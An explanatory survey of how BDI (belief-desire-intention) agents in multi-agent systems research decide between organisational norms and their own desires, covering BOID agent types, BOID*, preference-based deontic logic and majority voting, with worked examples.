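# How BDI agents decide whether to follow external norms or their own desires

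## What is a BDI agent, and why is a norm not just another desire?

A BDI agent is a computer program, or a model of a reasoner, whose behaviour comes from its beliefs about the world, its desires, and the intentions it has committed to. The design grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on human planning in the 1980s, and programmers have since used it to manage air traffic, diagnose faults on the space shuttle and model air combat. When such an agent joins an organisation, it comes under rules that somebody else wrote, which can require things it does not want. How it should choose is a standing problem in the study of multi-agent systems, in which programs have to work alongside one another. Proposed answers range from following a fixed order of priority to comparing the consequences of each choice.

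### Beliefs, desires, intentions and the loop that joins them

"Belief" and "desire" are technical labels here, and a belief may be just a row in a database. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, use air-traffic control to argue for three separate stores. A system that sequences arriving aircraft gets wind readings only from some aircraft, at some places and times, so it has to keep a running record of the likely state of the world. This record is its beliefs. Its desires are the several objectives it has at once (land one aircraft at a given minute, land another shortly after, keep the runway busy), and it may not be able to achieve them all.

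Decision theory could pick an action from beliefs and desires alone. The third store helps the system deal with changes that happen after it starts deciding. For example, the wind may shift while the system is still computing, or while an aircraft is flying the route it has received. Recomputing after every change takes time that the system needs for acting, but carrying a plan through regardless risks pursuing an objective that has become impossible. Rao and Georgeff's solution is to store the chosen course of action, the intention, and reconsider it only now and then.

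Bratman (1984) had drawn the same distinction for people in *Two Faces of Intention*. He observed that he could rationally desire both to play basketball today and to finish a paper today, even knowing that he could not do both, but that it would be irrational to intend both. Intentions, unlike desires, have to fit with one another and with the agent's beliefs, because people use them to coordinate their plans.

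Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this into a design for an agent with limited computing time. Someone who has planned to attend a meeting has a problem to work on (how to get there), can ignore options that would make her miss it, and can make other plans on the assumption that she will be there. In their design, a filter removes options that are incompatible with existing plans before the agent weighs the rest. An override lets an incompatible option through if it meets certain conditions, and the agent then reconsiders the old plan. If the override is too sensitive, the agent's plans save it no work, and if it is not sensitive enough, the agent misses changes that matter. In this literature, "commitment" roughly means an agent's resistance to reconsidering its plans.

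The working version of Rao and Georgeff's architecture adds a library of plans. Each plan has a triggering event, a precondition that must hold before the agent can use it, and a body of actions and subgoals. The agent then runs through the same cycle again and again:

1. The option generator reads the queue of recent events and lists the options they open up.
2. The deliberator selects some of these options.
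3. The agent adds the selected options to its intentions, which is the moment of commitment.
4. If an intention calls for an action now, the agent performs it.
5. The agent adds any new outside events to the queue.
6. The agent drops the desires and intentions it has fulfilled, and those that have become impossible.

Agents differ in how firmly they hold to step 3. A blindly committed agent refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments. A single-minded agent lets new beliefs undo a commitment, and an open-minded one lets new desires do so too. The sequencing agent in OASIS, an air-traffic system on trial at Sydney airport when Rao and Georgeff wrote, was single-minded. It kept to its landing order until it believed that all the aircraft had landed, or until it stopped believing that the next one could make its assigned time, so a change in the wind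 alone did not make it start again.

Conflicts between a rule and a desire arise in step 2, but the loop does not specify how the deliberator should resolve them. The loop also has no separate place for rules from outside the agent.

### Norms, roles and sanctions

A norm is a rule of a group or organisation about what its members must, must not or may do, and which they are able to break. In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues (2026) write each norm in five parts: whom it covers, whether it is a "must", "must not" or "may", what it demands, the conditions under which it applies, and what happens if it is broken. In their example, a passenger must have a valid ticket when riding public transport, or else pay a fine.

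The "or else" part is the sanction, the penalty for breaking the norm. It is usually another norm, since the passenger might also refuse to pay the fine, and the chain of norms ends only with a punishment that someone can force on the violator. Not all sanctions are fines. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg (2002), in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, list penalties ranging from a temporary loss of reputation to expulsion from the organisation.

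An obligation is what a norm or an agreement requires of a particular agent in a particular situation. The ticket norm covers passengers in general, and it obliges a passenger who is about to board to buy a ticket. Similarly, an agreement to buy a book obliges the person who ordered it to pay. A role is a position in an organisation that brings its own norms. For example, a university lecturer must follow rules that do not apply to students. An organisational expectation is what the organisation counts on an agent to do because of its role, such as turning up to give a lecture.

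Dignum, Morley and colleagues (2000), in *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents*, use "obligation" more narrowly, for rules with a specified punishment. In their example, everybody in an office starts at nine. If they do so only because they take their children to school first, this is just a fact about the office. Once nine o'clock counts as the standard, it is a norm, and people keep to it in the school holidays too. Nobody punishes a colleague who always arrives at ten, but he slowly becomes an outcast. The norm becomes an obligation when the employer makes it a rule and docks an hour's pay from anyone who is late more than three times. The broader usage treats both the standard and the rule as norms, and uses "obligation" for what either one demands of a given employee. This makes it easier to compare methods, since not all of them separate standards from rules.

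### Why open systems use rules that agents can break

A designer who controls every agent in a system can give them desires that together meet the system's needs. Jensen (2013), in *Deciding between Conflicting Influences*, contrasts this with open societies, where the agents come from different sources and nobody can assume that their desires match the common ones. López y López, Luck and d'Inverno (2004), in *Normative Agent Reasoning in Dynamic Societies*, give electronic commerce as one example, where self-interested programs represent different people and decide for themselves whether to join. An organisation that did not write its members' code has to influence them in some other way, usually through rules with penalties.

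It could still try to make violations impossible. An auction server, for instance, can reject any bid that breaks the rules. Hard constraints like this guarantee compliance, which is surely what a designer should want for some rules. López y López and colleagues acknowledge that norms exist to prevent conflicts between agents, and that letting agents break them seems to invite those conflicts back, but they reply that norms also cause conflicts. A norm can oppose an agent's own goals, two norms of the same society can clash, and an agent can belong to several societies with different rules. An agent that can't violate any norm has no way to resolve a conflict between two of them.

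Rules also apply in situations their makers did not have in mind. Winikoff and colleagues give the example of people who went out during complete COVID lockdowns because they felt they needed to see their families. Dignum and colleagues (2000) argue against building norms into an agent's code because circumstances change and make norms obsolete, and because the agent may have to deal with agents from other systems that follow different norms. They also reject the milder option of removing every forbidden goal before the agent deliberates, because the agent would then always obey when it could. For example, if an academic has a norm to attend the weekly seminar and an obligation to make a telephone call at the same hour today, she has to reason about both to decide what to do. But when an agent can decide to break a norm, other agents can anticipate what it will do only with some degree of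 reliability.

### The unpaid bill

Jensen objects to treating an obligation as another desire because the reasons behind the two differ. Adding the obligation to the agent's desires is the easiest way to fit it into the BDI loop, and the deliberator then weighs, for example, paying a bill against moving a box. But an agent with a desire to move a box from A to B typically just wants the box moved. If an agent "wants" to pay a bill before the due date, its actual desire is more likely to avoid the fine for paying late.

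The difference shows when the fine for paying late changes. An agent that stores "pay on time" as a plain desire keeps paying on time if the creditor abolishes the fine, whatever else it could do with the money, and gives payment no more weight if the creditor raises the fine tenfold, because none of its desires involves a fine. An agent that stores the obligation separately, alongside a desire not to pay fines, can adjust in both cases. Requests work similarly. An agent may take on a task it dislikes because it wants to help whoever asked, or because refusing would give it a bad reputation, and neither reason makes the task itself desirable.

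A defender of the simple scheme could answer that BDI agents already distinguish ends from means. Paying the bill could be a subgoal in a plan for avoiding the fine, and the agent would drop it once the fine was gone. This answer handles the case, but the defender must concede that the payment was never a desire in its own right, and must also assume that the fine is the agent's only reason to pay. Dignum and colleagues (2000) doubt that it usually is. They suggest that a decent society has a norm of fulfilling one's obligations, which gives agents a second reason to comply. If one agent pays out of respect for that norm and another pays because the penalty is too high, only the first will keep paying once the penalty falls.

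Obligations are also owed to somebody. In another of their examples, Al has an obligation to do a task for Bob, and a second norm requires him to let Bob know if he does not intend to do it. A desire to do the task does not record that Al owes it to Bob, so Al could not work out from the desire alone that he must inform Bob.

In the opposing view, an agent treats norms and desires alike once it has decided which to follow. Dignum and colleagues (2002) describe desires, obligations and norms as distinct sources of motivation, but a decision process turns them into goals, which, unlike desires, must be achievable together. The agent then plans for every goal in the same way, whatever its source. In *Normative KGP Agents*, likewise, the programmer writes priorities that the agent uses to choose which goals to commit to, "personal or norm-driven". Tufis and Ganascia (2014) go furthest in *A Normative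 Extension for the BDI Agent Model*. Their agent checks a new norm for consistency with its other norms and its intentions. If it accepts the norm, it updates only its set of desires, and the rest of the loop runs as before.

Treating norms as goals has practical appeal because existing BDI software already handles goals. Winikoff and colleagues therefore turn each "must" norm into a goal with three plans: one for complying, one for knowingly violating the norm, and one for when it does not apply.

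The two views concern different moments, so they conflict less than they seem to. Once an agent has committed to buying a ticket, its reason for buying doesn't affect how it finds the ticket machine. The reason matters earlier, when the agent is deciding whether to buy a ticket at all, and again if it reconsiders. An agent that intended to pay only because of the fine should drop that intention when it learns that the fine no longer exists, which it can do only if it has kept track of why it formed the intention.

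Jensen uses the term "decision influence", or "influence", for anything the agent might choose to intend, including its own desires, other agents' requests and obligations to an organisation. Dignum and colleagues (2000) had already used the word, but their agents reason explicitly about which influences are norms and which are obligations. Jensen's agent ignores an influence's type. Obligations still differ from desires in the consequences the agent expects. It expects a fine if it leaves the bill unpaid, but not if it leaves the box where it is.

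### Worlds and rankings

Comparing influences by their consequences requires a way to represent how things might turn out. The usual representation is a possible world, which is one complete way things could be, defined by whether each basic statement under consideration is true or false. For example, the statements "the agent pays the bill on time" and "the agent gets a fine" allow four combinations of true and false. If nobody ever gets a fine for a bill they paid on time, three worlds remain.

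A preference ordering ranks these worlds from most to least preferred. It has to cover every pair of worlds, though it may declare two of them tied, and it has to be transitive: if one world is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. The ranking gives positions only, with no measure of how much better one world is than the next. A normality ordering ranks the same worlds by how expected they are. For an agent that would like to keep its money but dislikes fines even more, the two might look like this:

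| World | Preference | Normality |
|---|---|---|
| No payment, no fine | first | second |
| Payment, no fine | second | tied first |
| No payment, fine | third | tied first |

By preference alone, the agent should not pay, because its favourite world is one without payment. But the more expected of the two worlds without payment is the one with the fine, and the agent ranks that below paying. If the creditor stops fining people, only the normality column changes. The first world (no payment, no fine) moves up and the third (no payment, fine) moves down, so the agent now has a reason to keep its money.

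Alice, the agent in Jensen's case study, wants to stay at home but has an obligation to her employer to go to work. The quickest way to settle her conflict is to decide in advance whether obligations or desires always take priority, as the BOID architecture (beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires) does.

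## Can a fixed priority between obligations and desires settle the conflict?

A fixed priority always produces a decision. If obligations come first, Alice goes to work, and if desires come first, she stays at home. *The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) builds an agent around this idea. The agent is meant for a complex and noisy environment, where it receives more input than it can handle. Its main problem is choosing which desires and obligations to follow, before it works out how to fulfil them.

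### Four sets of rules

A BOID agent has four components: beliefs (B), obligations (O), intentions (I) and desires (D). Obligations are external motives, desires are internal motives, and intentions are the results of earlier decisions. Each component contains conditional rules of the form a ↪ w, meaning "if a, then w". For example, *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre, 2005) describes a belief component with the rules "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the streets are wet". The first rule has no condition, so its formal version is ⊤ ↪ rain, where ⊤ stands for a statement that is always true. Obligation rules have the same form, for example "if I go to the conference, I must not spend too much".

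These rules are defaults, which let the agent draw a conclusion as long as it contradicts nothing the agent has already concluded. People reason this way when they assume that a bird can fly until they learn that it is a penguin. Raymond Reiter published a logic for such rules in 1980, and Thomason's *Desires and Defaults* (2000) extended the approach to desires. Thomason treats prima facie desires, which count in favour of something, as defaults, but not what the agent wants all things considered.

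Broersen and colleagues list fifteen types of conflict, one for each combination of the four components. Four arise within a single component, as when a duty to be honest clashes with a duty to be polite. Six arise between two components. For example, an agent that wants to smoke in its non-smoking office has a conflict between desire (D) and obligation (O). The remaining five involve three or four components and are harder to spot. Suppose an agent intends to go to a conference, wants a luxury hotel, and has an obligation not to stay in a luxury hotel if it goes to the conference. Any two of these are compatible, but all three together conflict.

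### Building an extension

To reach a decision, the agent builds an extension, which is a consistent set of conclusions that its rules can't add to any further. It starts from W, its set of observations, which no rule can override. It then repeats these steps:

1. Find every rule a ↪ w that is applicable to the current set E. A rule is applicable if a is in E and the negation of w is not.
2. Among the applicable rules, take the one with the lowest value of ρ.
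3. Add its conclusion w to E, along with everything that follows logically from the enlarged set.
4. Stop when no rule adds anything new.

In symbols, E₀ = W and Eᵢ₊₁ = Th(Eᵢ ∪ {w}), where Th(S) is the set of all logical consequences of S, and w is the conclusion of the rule chosen in step 2. The extension is the union of all the Eᵢ.

The priority function ρ (rho) gives each rule its own whole number. It settles conflicts only through the order in which rules fire. Once w is in the set, it blocks every later rule that would conclude "not w".

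Read literally, the 2001 definition still counts a rule as applicable after it has fired, so the rule with the lowest number would fire forever, blocking all other rules. *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) closes this small gap by requiring that w is not already in the set. It also reverses the numbering, so that the highest number goes first. The examples below use the extra condition but keep the 2001 numbering.

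### Agent types as orders of letters

An agent type restricts ρ so that all the rules of one component come before all the rules of another. A complete type is therefore an order of the four components. A BIOD agent, for instance, applies beliefs first, then intentions, obligations and desires. There are 24 such orders, but Broersen and colleagues consider only the six that start with beliefs, and they call agents of these types realistic.

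Putting beliefs first prevents wishful thinking. In an example from Thomason, an agent wants a long vacation but believes that it can't get time off work and that it can't go on vacation without time off. A realistic agent first concludes that there will be no vacation, and this blocks the desire. If desires come first, the agent concludes that it will go on vacation and that it will get no time off.

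The other named types add constraints to the realistic one:

| Type | Added constraint | Complete orders that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple-minded | I before both O and D | BIOD, BIDO |
| Stable | I before D | BIOD, BIDO, BOID |
| Social | O before D | BIOD, BOID, BODI |
| Selfish | D before O | BIDO, BDIO, BDOI |

The papers do not use these names consistently. The table follows Dastani and van der Torre for "stable" and "selfish". In the 2001 paper, "stable" means the same as "simple-minded", and the list of selfish types leaves out BIDO, even though BIDO is the selfish agent in that paper's example.

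Calling an agent "social" means only that it ranks obligations above desires, so its intentions may still override its obligations. If a BIOD agent intends to go to the cinema and then acquires an obligation to visit its mother, it goes to the cinema unless something makes it reconsider its intentions. Broersen and colleagues accept this result because the purpose of intentions is to make behaviour stable. They call an agent "super-social" if it ranks obligations above intentions as well as desires, and "super-selfish" if it ranks desires above both obligations and intentions.

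### The same trip for a social and a selfish agent

Dastani and van der Torre work through a trip to a conference in Washington. The agent has five rules:

- **I1:** I intend to go to Washington.
- **O1:** If I go, I must take a cheap room.
- **D1:** If I go, I want to stay close to the conference site.
- **B1:** If I go and take a cheap room, I will not be close to the site.
- **B2:** If I go and stay close to the site, my room will not be cheap.

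For a social agent of type BIOD, ρ is 1 for B1, 2 for B2, 3 for I1, 4 for O1 and 5 for D1. For a selfish agent of type BIDO, ρ is instead 4 for D1 and 5 for O1, and the other values are the same. These values follow the order of the letters in each type's name, because the values printed with the example would make the "social" agent choose the room near the site. Neither agent starts with any observations.

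| Step | Social agent (BIOD) | Selfish agent (BIDO) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I1 fires: go | I1 fires: go |
| 2 | O1 fires: cheap room | D1 fires: close to the site |
| 3 | B1 fires: not close to the site | B2 fires: no cheap room |
| 4 | "Not close" blocks D1 | "No cheap room" blocks O1 |
| Extension | go, cheap room, not close | go, close, no cheap room |

The agents diverge at step 2, but the conflict only becomes visible at step 3. O1 and D1 do not contradict each other directly, because one is about price and the other is about location. Without B1 and B2, both rules would fire in either agent, and the agent would look for a cheap room next to the conference site.

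The main example in the 2001 paper has this problem. A secretary has booked an expensive flight for an agent going to a conference. The agent must not overspend, which with this flight means taking a budget hotel, but it wants a better one. According to the paper, the selfish agent ends up with the conference, the expensive flight and the better hotel. By the paper's own definition, however, the obligation rule should still fire after the desire, because no belief rule lets the agent infer that the expensive flight and better hotel together cost too much. The agent would take the better hotel and also conclude that it had kept to its budget.

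Adding one more belief rule fixes the example. But a designer who relies on priorities has to write enough belief rules, in enough directions of inference, for the agent to detect each conflict, because the priority order has no effect on undetected conflicts.

### Considering effects before committing

BOID's feedback loop produces step 3 in the table. After any obligation, intention or desire fires, the agent sends the enlarged set back to the belief component before trying anything else. A desire to go to the dentist can therefore lead to a belief that there will be pain, though not to a desire for pain. Similarly, an obligation to go and help the neighbours may lead to an obligation to tell them you are coming. The agent works out these consequences before it commits to anything, because only the finished extension goes to the planner.

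Broersen and colleagues justify this design with the case of Al, who must tell Bob if he does not intend to do Bob's task. Al is also obliged to do a task for Chris, and he can't do both. Many methods for resolving conflicts isolate the smallest set of statements that clash, which here is the pair of tasks. That set leaves out the norm about telling Bob, which only comes into force once Al decides against Bob's task. Yet this norm may matter more than the task itself. If the task is trivial, skipping it does little harm, but failing to tell Bob could give Al a reputation for being unreliable. Al therefore needs to work out the consequences of each choice before he picks one.

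This requires more than one extension, but an agent whose rules all have different priorities builds only one. The full version of BOID therefore allows ties. When several applicable rules share the best value of ρ, the agent applies each rule to a separate copy of the set and continues from each copy. In an example from Dastani and van der Torre, an agent believes it is in a non-smoking area, intends to smoke, and intends not to smoke in non-smoking areas. If the two intentions have equal priority, the agent gets two extensions, one in which it smokes and one in which it does not. Whole components can also tie. Broersen and colleagues (2005) note that the priority order can be partial, for example with no general preference between desires and obligations.

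Another component then ranks the extensions and sends the best one to the planner. If the planner can't find a workable plan for it, the component sends the next best one. The chosen extension supplies the intentions for the next round of deliberation.

The 2001 paper leaves open what makes one extension better than another. It lists several strategies, such as choosing at random, choosing the extension with more desires, or choosing the one that overlaps most with the others, and notes that all of them have drawbacks. It also mentions attaching gains and losses to the rules, as a separate line of research. BOID's answer is therefore incomplete whether or not the priority order is strict, because a strict order produces a decision without comparing alternatives, while an order with ties leaves the agent with alternatives but no agreed way to compare them.

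### Ranking one's own goals against those of a role

An agent that joins an organisation usually takes on a whole role at once, including its goals. *Role-Assignment in Open Agent Societies* (Dastani, Dignum and Dignum, 2003) examines what it means for an agent to "enact" a role. It sets out the conditions under which an agent can take up a role, the possible relations between roles and agents, and how an agent's architecture and functions must change when it enters an open system.

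The conflict between obligations and desires reappears here as a conflict between two sets of goals. An employee's role may include the goal of keeping a shop open until six, while her own goal is to be home by five. A fixed ranking can settle this, as it does in BOID, by always putting the role's goals before the agent's own, or always the reverse. If the ranking depended on the role, the same agent could put the role's goals first as an employee and its own first as a member of a chess club, but the ranking within each role would still be fixed.

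### The selfish agent that gets itself dismissed

Jensen thinks that the division into social and selfish agents can be too hard, because even a selfish agent may do better by putting certain obligations ahead of its desires. As Jensen (2012) first presented Alice's case in a talk, she knows that she will be fired if she does not go to work. She needs five BOID rules:

- **D1:** I want to stay at home.
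- **O1:** I must go to work.
- **B1:** If I stay at home, I am not at work.
- **B2:** If I go to work, I am not at home.
- **B3:** If I am not at work, I will be fired.

If Alice is selfish, D1 fires first. The feedback loop then applies B1, so she concludes that she is not at work, and B3, so she concludes that she will be fired. "Not at work" blocks O1, and the extension is complete. Alice correctly predicts her dismissal before committing to anything, but she stays at home anyway. The strict version of BOID uses predicted effects to block later rules, but it has no step that lets the agent withdraw an earlier rule because its effects are bad.

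A defender of fixed priorities could add a desire that Alice presumably also has, **D0**, "I do not want to be fired", but this makes the result worse. D0 is applied before D1 because she wants to keep her job more than she wants a day at home. D0 puts "not fired" into the set, D1 adds "at home", and B1 adds "not at work". B3 is now applicable, but its conclusion contradicts "not fired", which is already in the set and so blocks it. Alice therefore plans to stay at home and keep her job. This is wishful thinking, even though she is by definition a realistic agent, with beliefs ahead of desires, because B3 was not yet applicable when D0 was applied.

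The example works if the designer also adds **B4**, "if I am not fired, I have gone to work". After D0, the feedback loop applies B4 and then B2, so Alice concludes that she is going to work and not staying at home, which blocks D1. A selfish Alice then goes to work for selfish reasons. This answers the simplest form of Jensen's objection, because selfish agents need not lose their jobs under a fixed order. But the designer has to foresee the dismissal, rank the two desires correctly and write the belief about dismissal in both directions. Jensen instead proposes letting the agent compare the expected consequences of its options.

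In *BIO Logical Agents* (2008), Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo adopt the BOID architecture and describe types of agents with beliefs, intentions and obligations in defeasible logic, a logic in which rules can defeat one another. They call an agent social if its obligations prevail over its intentions, which is close to BOID's "super-social" agent. They accept agent types in general but conclude that this notion of a social agent either requires more complex computation or has philosophical drawbacks.

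The easy way to build a social agent is to let each obligation block any intention that contradicts it. But such an agent gives up a plan whenever a contrary obligation appears, however minor, and so loses the stability that intentions are meant to provide. It also never decides to comply, because the forbidden intention never forms. Dignum and colleagues make a similar complaint about agents that remove forbidden goals before they deliberate.

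Alternatively, the agent can form its intentions freely, check whether they break any obligations, and drop some if they do. This is closer to how a considerate person behaves, but it can take much more computation. The conference, the expensive flight and the better hotel break the budget only in combination, so the agent has to decide which one to drop. With twenty intentions, the agent has over a million possible subsets to choose from, and it would soon run out of time if it tried them all.

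### What speaks for fixed types

Dastani and van der Torre defend agent types as a tool for designers. In many applications, designers cannot specify what an agent should do in each situation because they do not know the situations in advance, but they can still specify a general pattern of behaviour.

In one example, two friends each have a debt to settle, want to go on holiday, and intend to attend a conference, but can afford only one of the three. The first friend pays his debt. When he is in the same position later, he chooses the conference, and he goes on holiday only after the organisers cancel it and his mother offers to pay what he owes. The second friend tries to book a holiday straight away, and settles for the conference when the travel agencies are sold out. From these choices, one can guess that if each friend ought to visit his mother but would rather go to the cinema, the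 first will visit his mother and the second will go to the cinema.

This predictability is valuable in an organisation whose members come from different places. Knowing an agent's type restores some of the reliability that the organisation gives up when it lets agents break its norms. An employer could plan around a worker who always puts obligations first, or even one who never does. A worker who calculates afresh each time is harder to plan around, unless the employer knows what goes into the calculation.

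As for rigidity, Dastani and van der Torre agree that an agent may prefer some of its obligations to some of its desires, and other desires to other obligations. They solve this by dividing the components further. Alice's obligations could form two groups, with those she could lose her job for breaking ranked above her desires and the rest ranked below. She would then go to work but skip the office party. Since rules have conditions, the designer can be more precise by giving high priority to "if the employer dismisses absentees, go to work" and low priority to a plain "go to work". If the employer stops dismissing absentees, the first rule no longer applies, and Alice stays at home.

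With enough subdivisions, a priority order can reproduce almost any pattern of choices, including those of an agent that weighs consequences, but the designer has to do the weighing. If the employer replaces dismissal with a small fine, Alice needs a new rule for fines and someone has to decide where it ranks. Fixed types are defended as both predictable and flexible, but each refinement that makes an agent more flexible also makes it less predictable to outsiders, who could once have described it in a single word.

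### BOID*: giving priorities to purposes

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) share part of this dissatisfaction. Their revised architecture, BOID*, is meant to show the reasoning behind a priority. They consider an agent that comes across a drowning child on its way to meet a friend for lunch, as it had promised. In the original BOID, the agent has two obligation rules, "if I promised, meet my friend" and "if a child is drowning, help". A designer gives the second rule priority, so the agent helps. The outcome is right, but the agent has no representation of why helping comes first.

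These rules run from a present fact to an action. BOID* replaces them with rules that run from a purpose to the action it requires, as in "in order not to break promises, meet my friend" and "in order to save a life, help the child". This is a form of abduction, which is reasoning backwards from a result to something that would bring it about. All obligations and desires in BOID* take this form, while beliefs and intentions can run in either direction.

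The agent then deliberates in stages:

1. It applies its forward rules for beliefs and existing intentions. Because it promised, its current goal is to meet its friend.
2. It reasons backwards from its purposes. Keeping promises leads to meeting the friend, and saving a life leads to helping the child.
3. It discards any chain of reasoning that depends on a condition it firmly believes to be false. Here both chains survive.
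4. It compares the surviving chains by priority. Saving a life ranks above keeping promises, so the agent selects the second chain.
5. It revises its intentions. It adds "if a child is drowning, help" and downgrades the intention to have lunch.

The agent downgrades the lunch intention by setting its priority to zero. But under the rule for step 1, the lowest number goes first, so anyone who implements BOID* has to reverse one of the two conventions to keep the cancelled lunch from ranking highest.

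Separating the two directions also avoids a form of wishful thinking. Suppose an agent wants decaf coffee and believes that it can only have decaf if some is available. If it stores this belief as the forward rule "if I have decaf, decaf is available", it can conclude from wanting decaf that some is available. BOID* instead treats availability as a requirement for fulfilling the desire, so the agent forms only a conditional intention to have decaf if it is available. This intention has no effect until the agent learns whether there is any. If the agent believes that there is none, it forms an intention not to have decaf.

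Rule B4 in the repaired version of Alice's case had this risky form, since it went from keeping her job to what keeping it requires. It did no harm there only because going to work is within Alice's control. BOID* lets a designer write the rule as "in order to keep my job, go to work". A selfish Alice who ranks keeping her job above resting would then form the intention to go to work, and her rules would include the reason for it.

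BOID* keeps a fixed priority function, ρ, which in the paper's examples ranks beliefs first, obligations and intentions together second, and desires last. Saving a life outranks keeping a promise because the designer set that order. Similarly, Alice's ranking of job over rest would stay the same whether her employer fired every absentee or hardly any. Pandžić and colleagues plan to replace the priorities with meta-rules, such as that obligations matter more than desires in some situations, but they leave open how an agent would recognise those situations.

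## Can desires, obligations and norms be merged into one preference ordering?

A priority order such as BOID's ranks whole groups of motives, so that all obligations come before all desires or after them. Another approach gives each source of motivation its own ranking of the possible situations, then merges the rankings into one. Dignum and colleagues (2000) gave norms and obligations their own preference orderings, and Dignum and colleagues (2002) added desires and looked for ways to combine all three.

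Both papers use separate orderings for norms and obligations. The norm ordering ranks situations by their benefit to society, and the obligation ordering ranks them by the punishment the agent would suffer.

### Planning for duties that do not exist yet

Dignum and colleagues want the agent to decide whether to obey a norm, so they neither use norms to filter goals nor let a norm automatically create an intention. When a norm or obligation starts to apply, the agent adds a "deontic event" (an event to do with duty) to the queue that its BDI loop reads. Like any other event, it can trigger plans from the agent's library. The obvious plan is to do what the norm requires, but there may be others, and an unscrupulous agent could respond to a heavy obligation by leaving the country.

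Deontic events alone do not help Al, because his duty to tell Bob arises only once he has decided against Bob's task. He would drop the task in one cycle of the loop and find out in the next that he has to tell Bob. If he then has no way to reach Bob, he must either accept the damage to his reputation or try to undo his commitment.

Dignum and colleagues (2000) solve this with an extra step before the agent generates its options. In this step, the agent adds potential deontic events, which are duties that would arise if it made a particular choice. Each option it then generates is a set of plans that it could adopt together, and the deliberator chooses among them.

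In the full version of the example, Bob is Al's boss, and Chris, whose task Al can't combine with Bob's, is a co-worker. Without the norm about telling people, he has three options: Bob's task, Chris's task or neither. With the norm, he has eight:

- Do Bob's task, and either tell Chris or not (two options).
- Do Chris's task, and either tell Bob or not (two options).
- Do neither task, and tell both of them, only Bob, only Chris or nobody (four options).

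If obligations to a boss rank above those to a co-worker, a socially responsible Al does Bob's task and tells Chris. But the choice is less clear if Chris is under severe personal stress and the organisation has a norm against overburdening colleagues in that state. If this norm isn't ranked against the obligation to Bob, Al may do either task, as long as he tells the other person. Dignum and colleagues leave this choice to the agent's "personality", which is "legalistic" if it ranks obligations above norms and "social conformist" if it does the opposite. Al therefore still needs something close to a BOID agent type to choose between his options, even though he has a complete list of them.

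### How a ranking expresses a duty

Both papers use Prohairetic Deontic Logic, a logic of duty based on preferences, which Leendert van der Torre and Yao-Hua Tan developed in the 1990s. Its basic formula is O(p | q), meaning "if q holds, p ought to hold". The formula is true if the ranking of worlds meets two conditions:

1. A world with q but without p is never as good as a world with both.
2. In all the best worlds with q, p also holds.

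A preference ordering works well for contrary-to-duty obligations, which van der Torre and Tan define as obligations that are in force only if another obligation has been violated. One standard example is a set of rules for cottages, which say that there should be no fence, but if there is one, it should be white. Parent (2026) also discusses this example in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*. Once somebody builds a fence, the rules can seem to require both no fence and a white one. A ranking avoids the contradiction by putting "no fence" first, "white fence" second and "fence of another colour" last. The best world has no fence, and the best world with a fence has a white one, so both duties hold. Bill payments can be ranked the same way, with paying on time first, paying late with the fine second, and paying nothing last.

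Parent notes that preference-based logics handle exceptions less well. In an example from the philosopher John Horty, you should not eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you should. Nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds, but people do in the best worlds with asparagus, so none of the best worlds overall contains asparagus. The logic therefore implies that you ought not to be served any. An agent with this ranking would treat every exception to a norm as a violation in itself. Parent solves this by adding a normality ordering, so that a situation can be unusual without being bad.

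Prohairetic Deontic Logic also rules out contradictory duties within one ordering. Al can't be obliged to Bob both to send a report and not to send it, but he could have an obligation to Bob to send it and an obligation to Chris not to. Dignum and colleagues therefore use a separate ordering for each society's norms, and for each agent's obligations to each other agent within an organisation. Conflicts between Al's obligations to Bob and to Chris no longer make the logic inconsistent, but Al must now make a single decision from several rankings of the same worlds.

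### Voting between three sources

Dignum and colleagues (2002) also rank the worlds by desires. In general, they require only that a world rank above another if it fulfils all the same desires and at least one more. The norm ordering takes into account benefits to a society's members and to its cohesion. For example, parents who work on a school's grounds bring the community closer together than if they had sent money. The agent combines the orderings to choose its goals, though a strongly committed agent drops a current goal only for something much better.

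For a choice between two alternatives, they propose a simple vote: the agent picks the one that at least two of the three sources prefer. They defend each possible majority separately:

- If desires and obligations outvote norms, the agent took on the obligation by choice, so it presumably cares more about it than about the norm.
- If desires and norms outvote obligations, the main loser is the one agent to whom the obligation is owed.
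- If obligations and norms outvote desires, the agent avoids sanctions that could get in the way of its later goals.

The vote doesn't always settle a conflict, because a source may have no preference. In Alice's case, the vote is tied if no norm applies. A norm of fulfilling one's obligations would break the tie in favour of work, but it would also decide against every other desire that conflicts with a single obligation. For conflicts like Alice's, the vote would then work like a fixed priority of obligations over desires.

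### Three sellers and one book

With three alternatives, a different one may come first for each source. In the main example of the 2002 paper, a software agent has to buy its owner a book as cheaply as possible. It bids $35 on eBay and promises to buy from a broker, El Cheapo, if the broker finds a copy for under $30. The owner then needs the book by Monday, so the agent orders it from Amazon for $40. Moments later, the eBay bid wins and El Cheapo finds a copy for $28. The agent now has three obligations, but its owner needs only one copy and can spend at most $50.

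Cancelling the Amazon order costs $10. Not paying on eBay damages the agent's public reputation. Backing out of the deal with El Cheapo may cause some hassle, but nobody else will hear of it.

The paper gives only the top choice from each source, but its details suggest most of the remaining rankings. The agent wants to spend as little as possible, so its desires rank El Cheapo first at $38, then Amazon at $40 and eBay at $45, including the cancellation fee where it applies. The obligations put Amazon first, which makes sense if the $10 fee is the worst penalty. eBay comes second if damage to a public reputation is worse than hassle. The norms put eBay first because public commitments take priority. Suppose they also put El Cheapo above Amazon, because Amazon gets a fee if the agent cancels and El Cheapo gets nothing.

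| Rank | Desires | Obligations | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | El Cheapo | Amazon | eBay |
| Second | Amazon | eBay | El Cheapo |
| Third | eBay | El Cheapo | Amazon |

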